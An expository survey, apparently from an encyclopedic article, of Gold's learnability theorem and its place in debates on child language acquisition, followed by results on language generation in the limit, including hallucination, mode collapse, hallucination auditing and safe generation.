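Pinker's review introduced Gold's work to many psychologists. In it, he set six conditions for a theory of language learning. The theory must explain how children learn a language at all, how the same child could have learned any other human language, and how children learn one in about three years. It must also fit the speech children hear, the stages they pass through and their mental abilities. Pinker found no theory that addressed all six. Psychologists had concentrated on the last three and had rarely asked whether their proposed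 mechanisms could learn a language.

Gold's learners also failed some of Pinker's conditions. A learner that uses enumeration must test more than 10¹⁰⁰ grammars to get through all the finite-state grammars with seven words and seven placeholders. A program with a more efficient method still needed several minutes to find a grammar with two words and two placeholders.

Pinker also claimed that no procedure for learning from text could be more powerful than enumeration. This is false, because the class containing the set of all whole numbers and every one-member set can be learned from text, but not by enumeration.

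Pinker gave particular attention to restoring learnability by restricting the child's hypotheses, which he called "at least a weak form of nativism". He warned that a restriction would work only if the languages that the child considers likely and that fit the sample shrink to a single one as the sample grows. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the class containing only {a} and {a, b} is learnable even though both languages fit every text for {a}. Angluin published the exact condition the following year.

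Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover worked out one restriction in detail in *Formal Principles of Language Acquisition* (1980), building on earlier work with Henry Hamburger. They used transformational grammars, which first generate an underlying tree for a sentence and then move, delete or copy parts of it. In such a grammar, for example, "What did Mary buy?" comes from a tree in which "what" follows "buy". The learner already has the rules for underlying trees and must learn the transformations:

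1. The learner receives a sentence together with its underlying tree, which it is supposed to have worked out from the sentence's meaning.
2. It applies its current transformations to the tree.
3. If the result differs from the sentence, it adds or removes one transformation at random. Otherwise it changes nothing.

This learner doesn't have to remember earlier sentences. But it could have a wrong transformation that causes errors only in very deeply nested sentences, which a child might never hear. Wexler and Culicover proved that this can't happen if transformations obey certain constraints. One constraint prevents a transformation from reaching more than one clause down. Under these constraints, a learner with the wrong transformations makes an error on some sentence with at most two levels of embedding, such as "Ann thinks that Bob said that the dog barked". If such sentences keep appearing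 with at least some minimum probability, the learner reaches a correct grammar with probability 1.

Their learner gets much more information than a text contains, so the proof doesn't show that constraints alone make human languages learnable from text. Clark objects in *Learnability* that such a model assumes the child already has the trees and leaves some other process to find them. Linguists later abandoned the theory of transformations that the model depends on.

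Under the subset principle, a child always chooses the smallest language that fits the data and so, like a conservative learner, never has to retreat from one that is too large. But the principle helps only if the class of possible languages is already narrow enough. In the adjective example, a child who follows it guesses a limit of two, then three, then four, and never reaches the version of English with no limit.

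### Finite sets of grammars

Chomsky's later theory, principles and parameters, makes the class of possible human languages finite. In this theory, all human grammars share fixed principles and differ only in the settings of a finite number of parameters. If there are n parameters with two values each, there are at most 2ⁿ languages, or about 1.07 billion for thirty parameters.

Every finite class of languages is learnable from text. To find a tell-tale set for a language L, we take each language in the class that is a proper subset of L and choose a string of L that it lacks. The chosen strings form a finite set because the class is finite, and no proper subset of L in the class contains all of them. According to Clark, linguists used this result to justify theories with finitely many grammars. He thinks they were wrong to treat Gold's few positive results as the only ways language could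 be learnable.

A finite class of languages is learnable by some function, but a particular learner may still fail on it. Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler showed this in "Triggers" (1994), using three two-valued parameters that define eight languages. One parameter determines whether the subject comes before or after the rest of the clause, and another determines whether the verb comes before or after its objects. The third determines whether the verb must move to second place in a main clause, as it does in German.

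Their learner changes its grammar only when it can't analyse a sentence. It then changes one randomly chosen parameter, and keeps the change only if the new grammar can analyse the sentence. This method needs no memory for past sentences, and each step is small. But it can leave the learner permanently stuck with a wrong grammar.

Suppose the target is like English, with the subject first, the verb before its objects and no rule about second place. The learner currently puts the subject last and the verb before its objects, but also moves the verb to second place. Its basic order is verb, object, subject. Because the subject can move to the front when the verb goes second, the learner can still analyse "Mary reads books". It can't analyse "Today Mary reads books", where the verb is third, and no single change helps:

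- If the learner changes the position of the subject or of the objects, the verb must still be second.
- If it drops the rule about second place, the order becomes "Today reads books Mary".

So the learner keeps its current grammar, however many English sentences it hears. Gibson and Wexler suggested that children might begin without the rule that puts the verb in second place, and be unable to adopt it until later. This would add an assumption about how children develop to the assumption that there are only eight languages.

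### Complexity, biases and missing sentences

Many critics of the nativist argument misstated Gold's theorem when they attacked it. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), Terrence Deacon wrote that the theorem shows natural grammars cannot be discovered because they are complex and their rules are hidden beneath the surface of sentences. His account, like the claim by Elman and colleagues about relative clauses, treats unlearnability as a property of individual languages. Jesse Prinz wrote in 2002 that there are too many possible grammars to choose from without information about which ones are wrong. Johnson rejects both Deacon's and Prinz's accounts because the proof depends on how the languages are related, not on their complexity or number.

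Fiona Cowie, a philosopher critical of nativism, wrote that children are not "Gold-style learners", because they don't test every logically possible grammar or have unlimited memory. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff similarly described Gold's learner as unbiased. Johnson suspects that they confused the theorem with identification by enumeration. Even a learner that uses enumeration doesn't test every grammar in an infinite class, since it would then never settle on one. The theorem covers learners with every kind of bias and memory limit.

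Cowie also suggested that general biases, such as a preference for more general hypotheses, would be enough to make natural languages learnable. Johnson replies that no bias can make a class with the Gold Property learnable. This refutes Cowie's suggestion only if human languages form such a class. A learner with a general bias identifies some languages and not others, and those it identifies might include all human languages. But Cowie would have to show that they do, which takes more than naming a bias.

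Prinz proposed that children predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as negative evidence. Johnson rightly objects that Gold's theorem still applies, but it applies only to learners who must succeed on every text. The results of Horning, and of Chater and Vitányi, are compatible with prediction helping children learn from the speech they actually hear.

Scholz argues that inferring rules from missing sentences would mislead a child. A child who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause would conclude that the combination is ungrammatical. Every child never hears countless such combinations, so the mistakes would keep coming. This is a problem only if the child treats every absence as evidence, because a child who takes expected frequencies into account wouldn't expect to hear two such rare words together and would conclude nothing from not hearing them.

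Clark and Lappin (2009) formalized this idea. They assume that the probability of a grammatical string can't fall below certain lower bounds. If a string doesn't appear after enough examples, the learner can infer that it is probably ungrammatical. This lets the learner simulate a limited number of membership queries, even if the examples include some ungrammatical strings. The account depends on the lower bounds, which Clark and Lappin say are independently justified.

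### Sets of sentences and mental grammars

Chomsky warned in 1986 that research in Gold's tradition has limited relevance to the mind. It treats languages as sets of sentences, while linguists want to explain the grammar in a speaker's mind. It also ignores the structure a grammar gives each sentence. For example, one grammar may build strings of *a*'s by adding two at the right end each time, and another by adding one on each side. Both generate exactly the strings with an even number of *a*'s, but the first groups *aaaa* as [[aa]aa] and the second as [a[aa]a].

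Johnson answers that we can interpret a learner's guess as a state of the brain. To succeed, the child's brain must then reach a state that corresponds to the target language. Requiring the correct structure as well only makes the task harder. If no learner can find out from the examples which strings belong to the target, none can find out both the strings and their structure.

Johnson also suggests including the structure in the examples, so that the learner sees [[aa]aa] instead of *aaaa*. The theorem then applies only if the new class of structured languages itself has the Gold Property, which the extra structure can remove. In an extreme case, every sentence carries a mark showing which language it belongs to, so the first example identifies the target.

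### Bold Bonnie and Cautious Connie

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz explained the theorem in 2003 with two imaginary learners. Bold Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language, and she can't recover if the target is a finite part of it. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits the examples, so in a superfinite class she fails on every infinite target. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney had proposed that children avoid the problem by learning conservatively. Scholz used the two learners to answer him, since Connie fails even though she is as conservative as possible.

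A learner can also fail in ways that the two characters don't. The earlier learner that waits through 1,000 examples recovers from guesses that are too large, but it fails because it may never settle on L∞.

Scholz argues that the theorem threatens a theory of children's learning only if all of Gold's assumptions apply to children, and describes three ways to reject one:

- Children don't learn by testing hypotheses. Scholz attributes this position to the theory of principles and parameters.
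- Children's input is more than a text. Scholz attributes this position to statistical theories such as Horning's.
- Learning a language doesn't mean finding a grammar that generates exactly its sentences. Pullum and Scholz take this position themselves.

Parameter theories are compatible with Gold's theorem because they allow only finitely many languages. Describing learning as parameter setting does not by itself avoid the theorem, because setting parameters is also a function from examples to languages.

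Rejecting exact grammars changes the problem because it loosens the test of success. For example, two people may disagree about an unusual sentence even though both have learned English. By Alves's result, a looser test can help with a class that has the Gold Property only if the languages in the chain get arbitrarily close to their union. This is plausible for the versions of English with different limits on adjectives if we weight sentences by how often people use them, because a limit of seventeen adjectives affects almost nothing that anyone says.

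### Identifiable and acquirable

Johnson's own criticism of the nativist argument concerns two senses of "learnable". A class is identifiable if it meets Gold's test. It is acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment for a language in the class, acquires that language or a sufficiently similar one between the ages of one and five.

Identifiability requires only one successful learning function, which need not resemble a child but must succeed on every text. Acquirability requires nearly all normal children to succeed, but only with normal input. Unlike identifiability, it also sets a deadline and allows the child to learn a language similar to the target.

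Johnson's argument against fixed deadlines relies on texts that contain only sentences shared by two languages until the deadline has passed. It shows that no learner can meet a deadline on every text, but not that children can't meet one on the speech they normally hear. If one sentence in a thousand distinguishes the two languages, and sentences occur independently, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all shared is about 1 in 22,000. A child who hears normal speech could therefore almost always meet a deadline.

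Johnson concludes that neither identifiability nor acquirability entails the other. An identifiable class can easily fail to be acquirable. For example, any class containing a single language is identifiable, even if that language consists of all the strings with a prime number of words, which presumably no child would acquire.

Conversely, though less obviously, if there are limits on what children can hear and one child could acquire every language in a class exactly, that class is identifiable. Suppose no child hears more than ten million sentences before the deadline or any sentence longer than 1,000 words. If the vocabulary is finite, a child could hear only finitely many sequences of sentences. Any one child, considered as a function of what it hears, could then end up with only finitely many languages, and every finite class is identifiable.

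Excluding abnormal texts is therefore not enough to separate the two notions under these assumptions. Johnson's conclusion also depends on allowing children to acquire a language that is only similar to the target. Suppose a child hears four adjectives in a row and concludes that there is no limit on the number allowed. If the limit is seventeen, the child has still acquired a language very close to the target. The versions of English with different limits could then be acquirable even though no learner can identify them all.

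This distinction creates a dilemma for the nativist argument. If "learnable" means acquirable, premise 4 is true, but Gold's theorem doesn't support premise 1. If it means identifiable, the theorem supports premise 1, but children's success doesn't establish premise 4, because children never have to cope with texts designed only to mislead them. Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no difficulty in ordinary use.

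A nativist could use the finite-class argument to defend premise 4 under the second reading, at least if children acquire their languages exactly. But this defence makes premise 2 harder to maintain, because the class would be finite only as a result of children having limited time and hearing sentences of limited length, which doesn't require innate knowledge of grammar.

Johnson's dilemma weakens the inference from Gold's theorem but doesn't explain how children learn their first language. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, criticises researchers who dismiss Gold's assumptions as unrealistic but barely explain which ones are at fault or how their own theories avoid unrealistic assumptions. Saying only that children receive normal input is open to the same criticism. If the distribution could be anything, random samples don't extend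 what a learner can reliably identify, so a theory has to specify what is normal about the speech children hear.

### Limits that the learner doesn't know about

Even if the class of human languages is limited, a child may not know the limits. Clark and Lappin distinguish two classes that discussions of Gold's theorem often confuse. A learner's hypothesis class contains every language it might guess, while its learnable class contains only the languages it identifies from every text.

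One of their examples is a learner that memorises sentences and sees at most 1,000 examples. It can't learn a language with a million sentences, so the class of languages it can learn is limited. But its program contains no description of that limit, which results from the number of examples. The same program could learn larger languages if it saw more.

Another of their learners can guess any context-sensitive language. It assumes that sentences arrive in order of length, so it treats a string as ungrammatical if a longer one appears first, and it guesses the smallest grammar that fits. If a short sentence arrives late, the learner starts memorising instead. It succeeds on any infinite context-sensitive language when the sentences arrive in that order, but it fails Gold's test on all of these languages because some texts use a different order. So a learner may be able to learn only a narrow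 class of languages even though it can guess a wide one.

The philosopher Robert Matthews wrote in 2001 that learners could succeed if the class of natural languages is suitably limited and they know and use the limits. Clark and Lappin argue that learners don't need to know the limits. They cite a learning algorithm that Clark and Rémi Eyraud published in 2007. If it finds two strings in the same context, it treats them as interchangeable everywhere. From "look at the dog", "look at the cat" and "I want a dog", it infers "I want a cat".

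Under this rule, a language that contains *a* and *aa* must also contain *aaa*. Both strings can stand alone as sentences, so we can replace the first *a* of *aa* with *aa*. Repeating this step gives every longer string of *a*'s. The finite language {a, aa} is therefore not in the learnable class, so Gold's theorem doesn't apply to the class. The learner never checks whether a language belongs to this class. In general, no program can determine whether a context-free grammar generates a language that follows the rule.

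English doesn't follow this rule exactly. "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please" are both grammatical, and so is "John is eager to die", but "John is easy to die" isn't. Clark presents the learner as a first step toward methods that handle richer grammars.

Heinz gives more examples of learnable classes that cut across the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages. These classes may contain infinitely many infinite languages, but they leave out some finite ones. He suggests that the rules for which sounds can appear together in a word all belong to small classes within the regular languages. In Chumash, a Native American language of California, for example, the *s*-like sounds in a word must agree. A learner could discover such a pattern by recording which sounds ever occur before which others in a word, and rejecting words with any other pair. Again, hearing *aa*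 makes this learner accept *aaa*.

These learners start with a bias, because a rule for generalising from examples is one. Clark writes that there is no substantial disagreement about whether children have innate biases. The dispute is over how rich these biases are and whether they are specific to language. A rule about replacing one string with another might apply to other kinds of sequence, while a list of parameters for subjects and verbs would not. Gold's theorem can't settle this dispute, because its proof doesn't distinguish general biases from language-specific ones.

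Clark and Lappin think that computation poses a greater problem for the child than the lack of negative evidence. Even if the examples contain enough information to determine a grammar, the child must still find that grammar in a reasonable time. Nearly all the efficient methods Clark and Lappin know of build grammars from observable properties of the language, such as which strings occur in the same contexts. They think this supports the view that children learn mainly from data. But so far the evidence comes from mathematical proofs about algorithms, and Clark doesn't claim that children use any of them.

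## Generating valid sentences without identifying the language

Identification requires a learner to determine exactly which strings belong to the target language, but a speaker or a text-generating program only has to produce strings that belong to it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan made producing valid strings the test of success and kept the rest of Gold's model. A generator sees a text for an unknown language in a known class and outputs one string after each example, without being told whether the string is correct. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target and hasn't yet appeared in the text.

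Every language in the class must be infinite, because a text for a finite language would eventually leave nothing new to output. This restriction doesn't make identification possible. The class of infinite arithmetic progressions, for example, is still unlearnable, but generating from it is easy. If the examples include 3 and 7, the target must also contain 11, 15, 19 and so on.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any class of infinite languages that we can arrange in a list, a single generator succeeds on every text for every language in the class. Their theorem covers the classes of infinite regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages, none of which a learner can identify from text.

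### Critical languages

A generator that uses identification by enumeration and outputs new strings from its current guess can produce strings outside the target language. This happens because the generator, like a learner, can get stuck on a language that is too large.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator looks further down the list. It calls a language consistent if the language contains every example so far, and critical if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that comes before it. After t examples, the generator does the following:

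1. It takes the first t languages on the list and drops those that lack one of the examples.
2. It finds the critical languages among the rest.
3. It takes the last critical language and outputs the first string in it that hasn't appeared, using a fixed order of all strings.

If none of the first t languages is consistent, it may output anything.

To see the method at work, we can use whole numbers in place of strings, and the following list:

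- K₁ contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones.
- K₂ = {0, 1, 2, …}
- K₃ = {−1, 0, 1, …}
- K₄ = {−2, −1, 0, …}, and so on.

This class has the Gold Property, so no learner can identify every language in it. Suppose the generator orders the numbers as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3 and so on, and the text begins 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, −3.

| Step | New example | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
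| 1 | 0 | K₁ | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | K₂ | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | K₃ | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | K₃ | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | K₄ | 3 |
| 6 | −3 | K₅ | 3 |

At step 1, the generator considers only K₁ and outputs −1, which would be a mistake if the target were K₂. At step 4, K₄ is consistent but not critical because it doesn't lie inside K₃.

If the target is K₅, the generator uses K₅ from step 6 on. If the target is K₁ and new negative numbers keep appearing at this pace, the generator moves to K₆, K₇, K₈, ... without end. A learner that made these guesses would fail to identify K₁. But all the languages lie inside K₁, so every output is valid.

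### Why staying inside the target is enough

To prove that the method works for every list, suppose the target first appears in the list as Kⱼ. The text eventually rules out every earlier language that lacks a string of the target. The earlier languages that remain all contain the whole target, so Kⱼ is critical from then on. The generator considers Kⱼ once it has seen at least j examples. Any critical language later in the list is a subset of Kⱼ, because Kⱼ is consistent and comes before it. From then on, the last critical language the generator considers is either the target or a subset of it, so every output is valid.

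In identification, a guess that is too large or too small is wrong, and positive examples can correct only one that is too small. A generator can avoid guesses that are too large by preferring smaller languages, and a guess that is too small does no harm because any new string from the target is a valid output. In identification, a tell-tale set gives the learner enough evidence to guess the larger language. A generator never has to decide whether to make that guess, and it may never identify which of the critical languages is the target.

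As described, the method has to check whether one infinite language lies inside another, which no program can do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan removed this requirement by comparing the languages only on the first m strings. Their program starts with m beyond all the examples and raises it one step at a time. After each increase, it finds the last language that looks critical on those m strings, and outputs the m-th string if that language contains it. The search always ends, because raising m can only make languages stop looking critical. The choice of language therefore changes fewer than t times, and the final choice is infinite, so it contains a later string. The output is valid once the target is among the languages that look critical, because any of the first m strings in the chosen language are then also in the target. The program only needs to test whether a given string belongs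 to a given language on the list.

### Deadlines and mistakes

For a finite class of languages, a generator can produce only new, valid strings after a fixed number of different examples. Suppose the class contains the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. Every even-length string belongs to both languages, so no fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can identify the target, but a generator can output even-length strings from the start. In any finite class, some groups of languages may have only finitely many strings in common. Let m be the largest number of strings shared by any such group. After m + 1 different examples, the languages still consistent with the examples have infinitely many strings in common, and the generator can output any of those strings that it hasn't yet seen.

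This cautious rule isn't enough for infinite classes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a class in which each language consists of an increasing arithmetic progression and an arbitrary finite set of other numbers. All the examples so far may come from the finite set, so no new number belongs to every consistent language, and any new number the generator outputs could be wrong. The generator can still succeed by adding the difference between the two largest examples to the larger one, because eventually both come from the progression.

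A late deadline doesn't have to mean many mistakes. If two languages share exactly a million strings, a text can present all of these first and then force a mistake, but a careful generator makes only that one. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, proved that a generator for a class of N languages needs to make at most log₂ N mistakes, so at most nine for 1,000 languages. Their generator works as follows, on texts without repetitions:

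- Every language starts with weight 1.
- The generator outputs the unseen string whose languages have the greatest total weight.
- When the next example appears, languages that lack it drop to weight 0. Languages that contain the example but not the generator's output double their weight.

The example could also have been chosen as the output, so the languages that contain it can't have had more weight than those that contain the output. Doubling therefore adds no more weight than the example removes, and the total never exceeds N. The target's weight doubles with every mistake, so after k mistakes it is at least 2ᵏ, and 2ᵏ can't exceed N.

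For an infinite list, a similar method makes a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically with the target's position. But its last mistake may come later than with other generators.

### Classes too large to list

The theorem does not extend to the class of all infinite languages, which is too large to arrange in a list. We can defeat any generator by presenting a new string at each step and never presenting a string that the generator has already output. The strings we present form an infinite language, which is in the class, but the generator never outputs a new string from it.

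Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, found the exact condition under which a class of infinite languages can be generated in the limit, and checked the proof with the proof-verification program Lean. The condition is that we can give each language in the class a finite set of its own strings, called a witness, so that the following holds for every finite sample. If any languages contain the sample and have their witness within it, all those languages have infinitely many strings in common.

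The generator can then output a new string from this common supply. Unlike a tell-tale set, a witness doesn't have to exclude the smaller languages in the class. In the example with K₁, K₂, K₃, …, the witnesses can be empty, because every language that contains a sample also contains all the numbers above it. For classes that we can list, Li and colleagues showed that one-string witnesses are always enough.

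### Hallucination and mode collapse

A generator whose outputs only have to be valid may produce very little of the target. Suppose the target is all positive whole numbers, and the class also contains every set made up of the multiples of some power of 2 and finitely many other numbers. If the list is in a suitable order, the generator may output multiples of 1,024, then multiples of 2,048, and so on. All its outputs are valid, but they come from a smaller and smaller part of the target.

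Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compared the invalid strings their generator outputs early on with hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. They asked whether a generator must give up breadth to become valid.

To study this question, later papers have the generator specify, at each step, the whole set of strings it could output. The generator has exact breadth if, from some point on, this set and the examples so far together make up exactly the target. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that no generator can achieve exact breadth on a class that isn't identifiable if a program can decide which strings the generator could output. This condition holds for any generator that writes text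 one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as large language models do.

A second paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extended the result to all generators. A class that we can list allows exact breadth precisely when every language in it has a tell-tale set, which is Angluin's condition. Both directions are easy to show if learners may be any function. A learner that identifies the target can output all of it. Conversely, if a generator's set and the examples together make up the target, a learner can identify the target by choosing the first language on the list that equals their union.

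The same reasoning applies to many other standards. Suppose we only require a generator to score better on the target than on any other language in the class, by whatever measure we choose. We could then identify the target from the scores, so the class must again satisfy Angluin's condition.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that drawing examples at random doesn't remove the obstacle to exact breadth for the kind of generator they studied. If a class isn't identifiable, every such generator has at least one distribution for which its chance of missing exact breadth doesn't tend to zero. Without the demand for breadth, every class whose languages can be listed has a generator whose chance of error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

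These results, often summarised as a choice between hallucination and mode collapse, imply that every generator fails on at least one target in the class of possible targets. They do not imply that a generator fails on every target, or on any particular one.

### Missing only finitely many strings

A weaker standard, approximate breadth, allows the generator to miss finitely many strings of the target as long as everything it outputs is valid. A generator can meet this standard for some classes that no learner can identify, such as the class containing the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. The generator can always output every number except the smallest one that hasn't appeared. If the target is every number except 4, the generator eventually leaves out only 4. If the target is the full set, it always misses one number but never outputs an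 invalid one.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that approximate breadth is possible exactly when a weak form of Angluin's condition holds. The weak form requires every language L in the class to have a finite subset T such that any language in the class that contains T and is a proper subset of L lacks only finitely many strings of L. When this holds, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator achieves approximate breadth if it outputs all of its last critical language. Once the target's T has appeared in the input, every critical language inside the target contains T and so lacks only finitely many of the target's strings.

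Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, arrived at the same condition from a different definition, which they call exhaustive generation. There must be a point after which the text can stop at any time and the generator, continuing alone, will produce every string in the target that has not already appeared in its outputs or the examples.

Even the weak condition rules out the regular languages. Let L be the language of all strings with some number of *a*'s followed by some number of *b*'s. For any finite subset of L, let i be the largest number of *a*'s in any of its strings. The language of strings with at most i *a*'s followed by any number of *b*'s contains this subset but lacks infinitely many strings of L.

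The advantage of approximate breadth also disappears if the generator must be stable, meaning its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Stability matters in practice because developers eventually stop training a model and release it. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a stable generator can achieve approximate breadth only if the class satisfies Angluin's full condition. The generator in the example above isn't stable when the target is the full set, because the number it leaves out keeps changing. Suppose instead that a generator settles on some infinite set G for every text of the full set. Some finite run of examples then fixes G for good, as a locking sequence fixes a learner's guess. If the rest of the text leaves out one number that is in G and hasn't appeared, that number isn't in the target, but the generator can still output it.

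Negative examples remove the conflict. For any class of languages that we can list, some learner can identify the languages in it from an informant, so a generator can also achieve exact breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback, which includes examples of bad outputs. The support is limited because Gold's informant eventually labels every string, but human reviewers label only a small number.

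### How much of the target a generator can cover

Approximate breadth treats a generator that misses every second string the same as one that outputs almost nothing. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei therefore measured density, the share of the target that a generator covers. With the target's strings in a fixed order, density is the proportion of the first n that the generator covers as n grows. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2 in the positive whole numbers. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Kleinberg and Wei found a generator that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a non-trivial fraction of the target. So a generator can avoid the most extreme mode collapse without identifying the target.

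A generator that outputs one string per example can't be sure of covering more than half of the target, if we count only strings that it outputs before the text presents them. Suppose the target is the set of all positive whole numbers. At almost every step, the teacher presents the smallest number that neither the teacher nor the generator has produced. At steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the teacher instead presents the smallest of the generator's numbers still missing from the text, so that the text eventually includes every number. The teacher produces new numbers almost as fast as the generator and takes the smallest ones available, so for every large n, the generator is first with at most about half of the first n numbers.

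### What a generator has to remember

The generators described so far can use every example they have received. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, studied generators whose output depends only on the current example. They proved that such a generator can succeed on every countable class of infinite languages if each string appears only finitely often in the text and the generator outputs an infinite set instead of a single string. It needs a set because it has no record of which strings have appeared before.

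The following rule works. Suppose the current example x is the n-th string in a fixed order. The generator considers only those of the first n languages on the list that contain x. It starts with the first of these and intersects it with each later one in turn, skipping any language that would make the result finite, so the final set is infinite.

To see why this rule works, suppose the target is Kⱼ and x comes late enough in the order for the generator to consider Kⱼ. The generator skips Kⱼ only if Kⱼ shares only finitely many strings with some combination of earlier languages, and x is one of those strings. There are finitely many such combinations, so the generator skips Kⱼ for only finitely many x. Each of these appears finitely often, so from some point on the generator always includes Kⱼ in the intersection and outputs a subset of the target.

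A generator needs more memory to achieve breadth. If it has no memory, or remembers only a fixed number of the most recent examples, it can't guarantee a positive density for every class that we can list. For a class of k languages, the best general guarantee for such a generator is that its set infinitely often has density at least one divided by the largest binomial coefficient for k − 1. For eleven languages this is 1/252, and remembering the last million examples doesn't improve it, because long stretches of uninformative examples can separate the informative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to keep, keeping five raises the guarantee to 1/10, and keeping nine is enough to guarantee the whole target.

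Identification can also require far more memory than generation in finite classes, where both are possible in principle. In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) studied regular languages recognized by finite automata with at most s states. A generator whose memory is bounded by a polynomial in s and the alphabet size can eventually output only valid strings and miss none longer than 2s − 2 symbols, which is 38 symbols for twenty states. But identifying the target exactly requires memory that grows exponentially with s.

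The number of different examples that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator needs before it succeeds depends on their order and can be arbitrarily large. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that every countable class of languages has a generator for which this number depends only on the target language. They also proved that no program can guarantee this using only tests of whether a string belongs to a language, even for classes of two languages. The number of examples needed depends on how many strings the two languages share, and finitely many tests can't determine whether that number is infinite.

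### Errors in the text

Generation is more robust to false examples than identification. For any class that we can list, a generator can succeed despite any finite number of false examples. But a single false example can make identification impossible for the class of all sets that leave out exactly one number.

To show this, we add to the class every language formed by adding finitely many strings to one of its members. We can list this larger class too. A text for L with a finite set F of false examples is a correct text for the union of L and F, which is in the larger class. A generator for that class eventually outputs only new strings from the union. Once all of F has appeared, any such string must belong to L.

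Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, report that generation also remains possible for all such classes with infinitely many false examples if and only if the false examples' share of the text tends to zero. A single false example can matter for some classes that we can't list. Li and Zhang constructed one where a generator can meet a fixed deadline with a correct text, but with one false example no generator can meet even a deadline that depends on the target.

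### Detecting hallucinations

In 2025, Amin Karbasi and colleagues studied whether an auditor can detect a generator's hallucinations. The auditor sees correct examples from the target language and can examine the generator's possible outputs. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all of these outputs belong to the target. Without labelled errors, this is as hard as identifying the language.

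Given such an auditor for some class, a learner can identify the target language. For each language on the list, the learner runs the auditor on an imaginary generator that outputs all of that language's strings. It then guesses the first language that is consistent with the examples and passes the audit. This is identification by enumeration with an added test. The test keeps the learner from getting stuck on an earlier language that properly contains the target, because a generator for that language would hallucinate and the auditor would eventually fail it.

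Conversely, an auditor that can identify the target can detect hallucinations by comparing its current guess with more and more of the generator's possible outputs. If the generator hallucinates, the auditor eventually finds a string that proves it. With an informant, both identification and detection are possible for every class that we can list. The negative result applies to an auditor that must judge every generator correctly for every target. An auditor may still find many errors in a particular system.

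### Avoiding a harmful language

Some valid strings may be ones that a generator shouldn't produce. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) introduced safe generation, in which a generator must produce strings from the target while avoiding those in a harmful language. An example shows that this can be impossible even when ordinary generation is trivial. Suppose the generator sees one text for the target and another for the harmful language, and has to allow for the following cases:

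- For each n, there is a case where the target contains every string of *b*'s and the strings *a* to aⁿ, and the harmful language contains the strings *b* to bⁿ.
- In one further case, the target contains every string of *a*'s and every string of *b*'s, and all the strings of *b*'s are harmful.

Without the harmful language, the generator could output longer and longer strings of *b*'s. But in the further case, it has to avoid these and output strings of *a*'s. In case n, the strings of *a*'s run out, and it has to output strings of more than n *b*'s.

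We can defeat any generator by building the two texts in stages. At stage n, we continue both texts as in case n until the generator outputs a string of *b*'s, then move on to stage n + 1. If some stage n never ends, the generator fails in case n. If every stage ends, the two texts together describe the further case, and the generator has output harmful strings infinitely often.

The generator's output must be both valid and harmless. Assuming that the target language is small makes an output more likely to be valid, and assuming that the harmful language is large makes it more likely to be safe. In this example, making both assumptions may leave nothing to output. Labels for harmless strings would solve the problem. The generator could output strings of *a*'s until it learns that some string of *b*'s is harmless, then switch to longer strings of *b*'s.

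### The distance from real language models

A language model learns to predict the next token from how often different continuations occur in a large collection of text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator ignores these frequencies and works through a list of languages. They claim that generation doesn't fundamentally depend on frequencies, because it is possible even when an adversary chooses the examples, though they don't question the use of frequencies. Nothing in their proof resembles a neural network or its training, so the theorem doesn't explain how a neural network generates text.

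The generator in the theorem also has advantages over a real model. It has a list that is certain to include the target, it can test any string against any language on the list, and it can take as long as necessary. Nobody has such a list for "all true and well-formed English text", and it isn't clear that this phrase describes a definite set.

Users of language models usually provide a prompt and expect the model to continue it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts that have arbitrarily long valid continuations in every language in the class. This condition excludes prompts that have no valid continuation in some of the languages, such as a question that rests on a false assumption. To continue a prompt, the generator searches its last critical language for a new string that begins with the prompt.

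The negative results also don't apply directly in practice. They depend on infinite languages and on what happens in the limit, but a model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts. For such a model, breadth and hallucination are matters of degree. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala took this approach in a 2024 paper that Kalavasis and colleagues discuss. Under certain assumptions, they proved a lower limit on the hallucination rate of a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur. The limit is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20% and the training sample is large, a calibrated model hallucinates in at least about 20% of its outputs.

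## Inferring goals from observed choices

An observer may want to infer the rule behind a system's actions from the actions alone. One version of this problem has the same form as Gold's. Suppose a rule permits some actions and forbids the rest, and the observer sees only permitted actions, one after another. If we write each action as a string, the permitted actions form a language. The record of actions is a text for that language if the system eventually takes every permitted action.

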